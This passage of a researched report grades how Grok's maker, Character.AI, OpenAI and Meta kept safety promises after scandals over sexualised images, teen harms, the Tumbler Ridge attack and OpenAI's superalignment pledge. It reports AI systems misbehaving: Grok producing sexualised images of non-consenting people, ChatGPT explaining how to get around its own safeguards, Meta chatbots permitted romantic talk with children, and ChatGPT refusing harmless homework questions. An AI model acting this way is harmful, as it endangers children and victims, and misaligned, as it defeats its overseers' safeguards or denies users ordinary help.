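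X's safety account threatened consequences for anyone who used Grok to make illegal content, and there has been some follow-through. X told the Canadian regulator that it had suspended users for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police, though its threat had applied to "anyone". *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that xAI sued a user in July 2026. The article also reports that the American clearing house for child abuse tips could use fewer than 10% of xAI's referrals, because the company nearly always left out key information.

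Limiting the tool to subscribers was a weak measure by itself. It reduced the number of people who could make sexualised pictures on X, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that anyone could still make pictures for free in the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced broader curbs. Grok would no longer produce sexualised images in public posts and would face further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal". X did not list those places.

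Soon after the announcement, Britain's media regulator Ofcom called it "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis.

### What the testers found

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain decided to check. They gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told Grok that the subjects had not consented, and often that they were shy or had survived abuse. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

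| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 17 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had told Grok that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request. xAI replied to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies".

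The first batch began on the day of the announcement, so some of it may have come before the changes took effect, but the second batch doesn't have that problem. The share of images fell from 82% in the first batch to 67% in the second, though with samples this small the drop could easily be chance. The reporters also didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so their results don't show whether Grok would have refused those.

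These results are hard to reconcile with xAI's statement to the Canadian regulator that, from 14 January, it had "prevented" such images for all users of the app and of Grok on X. They fit better with X's public announcement, in which the only restriction that applied everywhere covered just public posts. Reuters agreed that the @Grok account was no longer producing such images in the same large numbers. Someone who read the announcement quickly could have missed how much it left out.

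Other measurements also suggest that the public feed improved first. The Canadian report cites AI Forensics, a nonprofit that examined more than 20,000 images Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Over half showed people wearing very little. By 13 or 14 January, the share in its sample was about 10%. Unlike the Reuters result, this share can fall because fewer people ask for such pictures, even if Grok fulfills those requests as often as before.

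*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026), however, describes a think tank's mid-January analysis in which an overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The two samples presumably came from different parts of Grok. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform. Hosting old images is a separate failure from generating new ones, though the difference may matter little to victims.

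### What regulators have done

The Canadian commissioner concluded in findings published on 11 June 2026 that both companies had broken the law. The first of his two objections to their response was that they took more than ten days to introduce technical measures after starting the crisis procedure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, almost exactly the period of the delay.

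The commissioner's second objection was the lack of evidence. X said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not give the original number. xAI supplied no figures for its app. The commissioner disagreed with X's claim, in an updated privacy assessment, that the incident "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol".

European regulators have moved more slowly:

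- Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January, but decided three weeks later that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists no provisional findings. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
- The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. It was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the act without assessing Grok in any of them.
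- Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X on 17 February.

Ofcom's case has led to one repair that nobody had announced. Its staff found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. The fault had little to do with Grok, but X fixed it after Ofcom privately reported the specific problem.

In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, on 23 November. By then SpaceX owned both X and xAI, and xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the company removed safeguards to attract users and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". If the states can prove this, the January post about "lapses" was misleading, because the removal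 was deliberate. X replied that it had "acted promptly to tighten its protections" after people found ways to misuse the tool. It had told the Canadian regulator that the tightening took 11 days for the public account and 17 for everything else.

The commissioner's recommendations led to the companies' most precise promises. The companies refused to suspend Grok's image tool but agreed to report on progress within three months. Within six months, they are to have a formal process for spotting privacy problems before a launch and to show that they are actively looking for sexualised images. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026), they also committed to quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence that the safeguards work, until the problem is fully resolved.

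If the deadlines run from publication, the first passed in September 2026 and the second falls on 11 December. The companies are supposed to send these reports to the commissioner, who cannot order them to comply or fine them if they don't. Outsiders will need him to publish the reports he receives.

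## What followed the statements about deaths and harm to children?

In three of the four cases below, a company was responding to deaths. In the fourth, reporters had found that Meta's rules let its chatbots flirt with children. The companies offered new protections, and some said they had begun work on them earlier. Much of what is publicly known about the chatbot conversations comes from lawsuits, which give one side's account.

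### Character.AI: from a pop-up to a ban

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide sued the company. According to Common Sense Media (2024), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, she claimed that the company had knowingly marketed a predatory chatbot to children.

On 23 October Character.AI published its condolences on X with a link to a new safety post. The safety post did not mention the death, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. In it, the company said it had invested significantly in safety over the previous six months, according to Anderson's (2024) summary in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*. It also announced a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide hotline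 if they typed certain things.

The company had already introduced the pop-up, so anyone could test it. Futurism reporters tried it with suicide-themed characters, where it mattered most. It rarely appeared, even when they said explicitly and urgently that they intended to die, and little had changed weeks later.

Two Texas families sued Character.AI on 9 December over harm to children aged 11 and 17. RetailWire dates the company's next safety post to 12 December. In that post, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers, trained to avoid sensitive or suggestive replies. Parents still could not see how their children used the app, and Gülen (2024) reports in *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* that the company was still developing parental controls. The first version, released in March 2025, was a weekly email showing which characters a teenager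 talked to and for how long, but not what they said.

After trying for a year to make teenagers' conversations safer, Character.AI promised on 29 October 2025 to end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and to introduce age checks (Kim, 2025, *Character.AI Implements New Safety Measures for Teen Users*). The ban took effect in November, so the company kept its most precise promise on time. The ban works only as well as the age checks, since a teenager who passes for an adult can keep using open-ended chat.

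Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company said a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data. A new owner could still reverse a voluntary ban, so outsiders should check again after the sale whether the ban is in place.

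### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide in his final months, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025), a republished New York Times article.

OpenAI published the post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) the same day. It did not name the family or mention the lawsuit, but it said that it had planned to write about the subject after its next major update and that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it do so sooner.

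In the post, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken during long conversations. The chatbot might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that goes against those safeguards. OpenAI published the post on the day it was sued over this fault, and few companies describe a fault so clearly in that situation.

The promises were much less definite. OpenAI's firmest promise was that parental controls would arrive "soon". It was also "exploring" ways to connect people with therapists and "considering" a feature that would alert a chosen friend or relative.

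A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI replaced "soon" with a deadline. It promised the controls "within the next month" and listed what they would do. It also described a plan for the next 120 days, until 31 December, but promised only a "focused effort" to launch as many improvements as possible, so it could leave out any one of them without breaking its promise.

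On 16 September, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI announced a system that would estimate whether a user was under 18. The company gave no launch date, but promised to treat users as teenagers when it was unsure of their age.

| Measure | What OpenAI promised | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | 26 August 2025: "soon"; 2 September: within a month | Launched on 29 September 2025 | Kept on time |
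| Age prediction | 16 September 2025: no date | Launch began on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow | Kept on time |
| Teenage settings when age is in doubt | 16 September 2025: no date | In a 2026 test, adult accounts stayed adult after users said they were 13 | Partly kept |
| Alerts to an adult's trusted contact | 26 August 2025: under consideration; 27 February 2026: "soon" | Launch began on 7 May 2026 | Kept on time |
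| Safeguards that last through long conversations | 26 August 2025: no date | New internal tests by February 2026, but no published proof that the safeguards hold | Unknown |

OpenAI launched the parental controls 27 days after it set the deadline. The launch post, *Introducing parental controls* (2025), closely matches the promised list. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, which switched on stricter content rules, and could turn off ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI would alert them if its staff saw signs of acute distress. It had also promised a way to turn off chat history. The post does not list this separately, though the memory setting may cover it. The controls work only if the teenager agrees to link accounts, and the teenager can unlink them later, which notifies the parent.

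The 120-day plan produced less by its end. Alerts to trusted contacts were part of one of its four areas of focus, but in February OpenAI was still promising them "soon" in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI began releasing them in May, more than four months after the plan ended, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

### Do the controls work?

Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and one of its directors called them "a good starting point" in the launch post. Less than a month later, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. In November it tested the alerts with messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Parents had to wait at least 24 hours for an alert, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

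Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin also tested the alerts, using a child's account linked to a parent's email address. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes triggered an alert, but conversations about fraud, hate speech, malware and violations of privacy never did. OpenAI had promised alerts only for acute distress, so the missing alerts do not break its promise, though a parent who relies on the emails may assume they cover more. ChatGPT also often refused harmless homework questions, for example about anatomy.

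The most thorough test is of a later product, ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. It is a set of filters and settings for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after it.

In one experiment, the testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's. They wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and added this to its help pages, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. The delay is a weakness in any case, since a parent may link the accounts because something seems wrong that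 evening.

Alerts did arrive on two accounts with weeks of conversations about such subjects. Before the launch, one account's two alerts came three hours and three days after the first message that called for crisis help. After the launch, the other account's two alerts came within an hour. The alerts may have become faster, but there were only four of them, and the testers suspect that the system responds more to a long history than to a single alarming conversation.

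The testers also recorded what help each ChatGPT reply offered. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for crisis help.

| The reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

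The results behind these averages differed widely by topic. The share of ChatGPT's replies that named a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% afterwards for depression, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so these figures can't show that the teenage settings caused the decline. The clinicians who reviewed the replies thought that much of the advice was sound, and ChatGPT consistently refused sexual roleplay.

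Age prediction did badly in a seven-day test. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about middle school and saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage settings. This may be partly because the system relies on how long an account has existed and its activity over time, and a new account has little history. But OpenAI had promised to assume that a user was a teenager when its information was incomplete.

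Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The rating reflects the group's judgement of how severe each harm would be and how often it is likely to occur, so a reader can accept the measurements without accepting the rating.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's measurements are more encouraging. In a post on 26 August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. That October it reported that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80% with an update to its default model. According to eMHIC's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations*, the work covered severe symptoms such as psychosis, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI.

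OpenAI defined a satisfactory response, ran the tests and recruited the clinicians who advised it. The clinicians' involvement makes the figures more credible than a purely internal score, but the clinicians were not independent of the company. OpenAI also gave no baseline for the 25% figure or for its sycophancy percentages.

The two sets of results could both be accurate. OpenAI judged whether a response as a whole met its standards, while Common Sense Media counted specific elements, such as a hotline number. Replies could improve overall and still mention hotlines less often. The two organizations also tested different versions of ChatGPT, up to a year apart.

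A year after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI was arguing that teenagers should use ChatGPT more, with protections. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), it compared keeping them off AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. It launched ChatGPT for Teens a month later. At the time, it faced "a string of lawsuits" over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

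Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the new rating on 8 October, and eight more state attorneys general sued the company six days later. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The company's safety statements are therefore part of the dispute, and even a promise that it kept on time could count against it if the states show that the protection doesn't work.

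### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta rulebook that let its chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed the document was genuine, and a spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies, and have been removed".

This explanation is strange because the document set out what the chatbots were allowed to say, and Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta said the removal was complete but declined to give Reuters the revised rules, so outsiders had to take its word.

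Two weeks later Meta announced interim rules. It would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers, and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it promised that from early 2026 parents would be able to block particular characters or switch off private chats with all of them.

Meta had promised parental controls for its AI characters by early 2026. In January 2026 it said it would instead suspend teenagers' access to the characters "in the coming weeks", until a new version with parental controls was ready. The promise therefore counts as replaced. For the time being, the suspension protected children better than the controls would have, because it did not depend on a parent finding the right setting.

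After the suspension, teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant, Meta AI. In November 2025 Common Sense Media had tested it alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using teenage accounts. The group credited the companies with improvements in suicide prevention, but found that the chatbots missed warning signs of other conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis, a problem that removing the characters could not fix.

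### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Later that month it emerged that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence in June 2025 and that staff had debated whether to tell the police, according to Owen and Hayes (2026) in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. OpenAI had banned the account but had not reported it.

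Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. They threatened to legislate if it did not improve its safety measures quickly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). Two days later Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, sent the government a letter.

O'Leary (2026) explained that OpenAI had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a referral to the police. OpenAI had since relaxed those rules, so that a user need not mention a target, a method and a time, and it would now report the same account. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban, and that OpenAI discovered it only after the police released the attacker's name. She made four groups of promises but gave no date for any of them.

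More promises followed in March, when Sam Altman spoke to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, and to the province's premier, David Eby. Solomon said OpenAI would apply its new rules to cases it had already flagged. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked. Altman also agreed to apologise to the town.

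| Promise | Evidence by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise to Tumbler Ridge | Altman has apologised publicly | Kept on time |
| Be open about referrals to the police | A policy post, one quarter's total and a promised report | Partly kept |
| Set up direct contacts with Canadian police | Nothing conclusive | Unknown |
| Direct users in distress to local help | Nothing conclusive | Unknown |
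| Get better at catching banned users who return | Nothing that outsiders can see | Unknown |
| Apply the new rules to old cases | The minister's account, which OpenAI did not confirm | Unknown |

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province says OpenAI never made the promised reforms. There is too little public evidence to confirm or rule out this claim.

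An opinion article in The Tyee (2026) had already argued that the promises were too narrow because they were mostly about reporting users to the police. This criticism looked stronger in September, when the magazine Mother Jones revealed some of the attacker's conversations, because they showed a problem that better contacts with the police would not fix. ChatGPT had explained how to get around its own safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

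OpenAI's next promises, on 30 October, did concern the chatbot. ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. It would also be able to end a conversation if someone seemed fixated on violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that these measures were to start arriving "in the next few weeks", so it is too early to assess them.

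In the same post, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that readers can learn little from this figure, because OpenAI gave no total for any earlier quarter, did not name the countries involved and did not say how many referrals led to charges. Even a rise would be ambiguous, since it could mean that OpenAI was catching more dangerous people or reporting more harmless ones.

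The second possibility matters to the people OpenAI reports. One news story that OpenAI linked to as evidence of success is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

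OpenAI promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. In March, Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, had suggested something similar, a law requiring AI companies to publish their rules for contacting the police and the yearly number of disclosures. OpenAI plans to report more often than that, but it has not committed to including the number of referrals or any other particular figure. It promised "meaningful findings", which lets it choose what to include.

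OpenAI has resisted outside attempts to get information. British Columbia's attorney general said the company refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On the day of the October post, The Canadian Press reported that OpenAI was contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI also lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). A company can have good legal reasons to protect even a dead user's messages, but these disputes make OpenAI's voluntary reports a poor substitute for disclosure that others can compel.

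### Pressure or planned work?

OpenAI can reasonably claim that it was already building some of these measures before the lawsuit. It said in its September 2025 post that it had started work on features for families and a council of experts earlier that year. It also went from "soon" to a working system with linked accounts, new content rules and trained staff to review alerts in 34 days, so it probably did not start from nothing on the day of the lawsuit. The lawsuit may have affected the launch date more than the decision to start the work. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also influenced the result, since OpenAI consulted them.

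Character.AI's claim that the work was planned is weaker for the teenage model, its most important early measure. The company said in December 2024 that it had developed the model "in the past month", according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). By its own account, it built the model after the first lawsuit.

The reasons for the ban a year later are harder to identify. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the timing pointed to litigation: "Lawyers have entered the chat." But Fortune (2025) also lists embarrassing news stories, including a BBC report that users had made chatbots imitating two dead British teenagers. Litigation and press coverage both added pressure for a ban, and no public evidence shows how much each contributed.

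Age prediction also had a commercial purpose. OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content on ChatGPT when the system was introduced, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), and it needed a way to tell adults from children. This motive doesn't make the system less useful to parents, but it gives OpenAI a reason to avoid mistaking adults for teenagers, which may conflict with its promise to assume that a user is under 18 when in doubt.

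Meta removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, so pressure from the press clearly came first. It is less clear what prompted the company's later steps. By the time of the interim rules, a senator had opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies. Meta announced the suspension of its characters shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms.

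In Canada, O'Leary said OpenAI would set up contacts with Canadian police at the ministers' request, the one measure she credited directly to them. But she said the company had made the most important change, relaxing its rules for referrals, "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about exactly when it had made such changes. If OpenAI relaxed the rules before the attack, it could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned, including the attacker's.

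## What came of OpenAI's promises when its safety staff left?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team meant to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". Compute is computing power, in practice time on expensive chips, and only the company knows how much each team gets.

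### The 20% pledge

The pledge is less precise than it looks. It gives an amount and, further down the post, a period of "the next four years", but it doesn't specify how the amount relates to the period. Suppose a hypothetical company runs 100 machines in its first year and doubles the number every year, to 200, 400 and then 800. Over four years that comes to 1,500 machine-years, a machine-year being one machine running for a year.

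| Reading of the pledge | Machine-years over four years | Share of the four-year total | Share in year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever the company has each year | 300 | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the original machines, for all four years | 80 | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| A fifth of the original machines' output for one year, spread over four | 20 | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The largest figure is 15 times the smallest. The words "secured to date" make the first reading less likely but don't rule it out, because a company can secure chips years before they arrive. If OpenAI had already ordered most of its future machines, a fifth of what it had secured would have been a great deal of compute. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to mean a fifth of everything.

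Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised compute. They said it got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One source said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end. The sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but their account fits what Leike had written under his own name, and the table shows the same confusion about the pledge.

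Some of the departures may not have been about compute. Sutskever had led the board's attempt to fire Sam Altman the previous November, as a separate Fortune (2024) article pointed out, so he had other reasons to go. By late August, however, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more researchers who had left OpenAI's work on the dangers of highly capable AI, including the co-founder John Schulman.

Altman replied to Leike on X that "he's right we have a lot more to do" and promised a longer post in the next couple of days. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published it the next day, keeping the only dated promise in the exchange. The post did not mention the 20%.

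In July five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied by letter that it would. He described the pledge as a commitment of at least 20% of the company's computing resources to AI safety over several years, and said it had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team.

The original post partly supports Kwon, since it says "we expect many teams to contribute", but it doesn't support the change from "superintelligence alignment" to "AI safety". OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the new team's work was in addition to the company's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. If those efforts now count, OpenAI could reach 20% while devoting very little to superintelligence alignment. Kwon's version is more generous in one respect, because it drops "secured to date" and so might apply to a much larger stock of chips.

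If the pledge was to the Superalignment team, OpenAI dropped it when it disbanded the team. If the pledge was to the research problem, it runs until July 2027, so its grade is "unknown", with a note that OpenAI changed the terms after a year. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures for either version.

### The exit agreements

On the day Leike published his criticism, the news site Vox reported a reason so few former employees had done the same. OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign.

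Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the clause should not have been in any document and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said worried former staff could contact him and the company would fix it.

Four days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held employees' equity, which gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel that equity. In two cases Vox examined, OpenAI had given departing employees seven days to sign. Altman's signature means he approved the cancellation clause, but it doesn't prove he knew about it, since executives do sign long legal papers without reading every clause.

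OpenAI acted quickly, and on 23 May began writing to former employees to release them from the ban on criticism, unless the ban was mutual. It also told them that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. The promise counts as kept on time, and OpenAI did more than Altman had offered, because former employees did not have to ask. It is also one of the easiest promises about staff to check, since every recipient had a copy of the letter and could show it to a reporter.

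The releases removed a financial penalty for people who had left, but current staff can still have reasons to keep quiet. In early October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The three were reportedly fired for mishandling sensitive information, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press. But they also wrote that people at OpenAI could disagree freely until that month, and mentioned a petition on slowing AI development that 394 employees had signed.

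### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, 11 days after Leike's criticism. It gave the committee 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the board, after which OpenAI would publish the ones it adopted. The members were five senior employees, including Schulman, and four directors, including Altman, who was therefore helping to review the safety of a company he ran.

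The 90-day deadline, 26 August, applied only to the committee's recommendations to the board, so OpenAI was not late when it published the results on 16 September. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the board received the recommendations on time, but they could confirm the most important result, which was that Altman and the employees left the committee and Zico Kolter became its chair. Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, had recently joined the board. OpenAI also said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

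For a long time the public could not tell whether the committee used this power. Kolter then testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, though Kolter did not give dates or reasons for the delays. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee does something, because he gave it under oath. It became public only because Musk sued.

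The same critics found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Without staff, it would depend on the company to tell it which risks need its attention. Its members are part-time directors who now also oversee OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Terms a state can enforce

Until OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its board could have abolished the committee. OpenAI wanted to turn its business, which a nonprofit controlled, into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company's board and a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to LAist.

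The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October 2025, sets out California's conditions. The committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The committee can stop a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not what shareholders would earn.

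The memorandum differs from a blog post mainly in that a court in San Francisco settles disputes over it and neither side can end it alone. But if OpenAI wants to weaken the committee, the memorandum requires it to notify the attorney general and does not require his agreement. The committee's powers also depend on a board resolution from September 2024, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish.

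An enforceable promise can still be vague. In one clause, OpenAI commits to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens", which it could satisfy with almost any measure. The table grades some of the other promises.

| Term | Evidence by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the committee's chair off the company's board | Kolter sits only on the foundation's board | Kept on time |
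| Have one more director who sits only on the foundation's board, within a year | Paul Christiano, appointed in September 2026 | Kept on time |
| Publish a report on progress towards the mission at least once a year | Nothing conclusive | Unknown |
| Give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign of staff for safety oversight | Unknown |
| Consider only the mission in safety decisions | Nothing that outsiders can see | Unknown |
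| Make senior staff available to the attorney general every quarter | Nothing that outsiders can see | Unknown |

Some of these unknowns are less worrying than OpenAI's unverifiable promises, because someone outside the company can learn the answer. For example, the attorney general knows whether the quarterly meetings take place, even if he never tells the public.

### The new director

The term about the extra director is the most precise of the six. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not met this term after ten months and had meanwhile appointed two bankers to both boards. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board and the safety committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models.

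Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, which would have meant he didn't count as independent of it. According to the foundation, he is only a non-voting observer there. The memorandum gives the committee's chair the right to observe the company's board too, so an observer can reasonably count as independent.

Another objection, though a pedantic one, is that California's wording requires one "current" director to serve only on the foundation's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. The parallel condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is clearer and requires at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board. OpenAI now has exactly two, so it kept the promise on time.

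In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results".

### The opponents' report card

In October, opponents of the restructuring published a one-year *OpenAI Report Card*. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. They point out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, where they have a duty to investors. This is a fair criticism of the agreement, but it does not show that OpenAI broke it, because the attorneys general had asked for only two foundation directors who were not on the company's board.

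The opponents are less careful elsewhere. They write that OpenAI met the deadline "just barely", though it had seven weeks to spare. They also suggest that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face affair. It may have been, but the deadline would also explain it. They write that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the clause is about resources the foundation reasonably needs and does not mention the committee. They also list the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among the teams OpenAI has dissolved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI says the team still exists.

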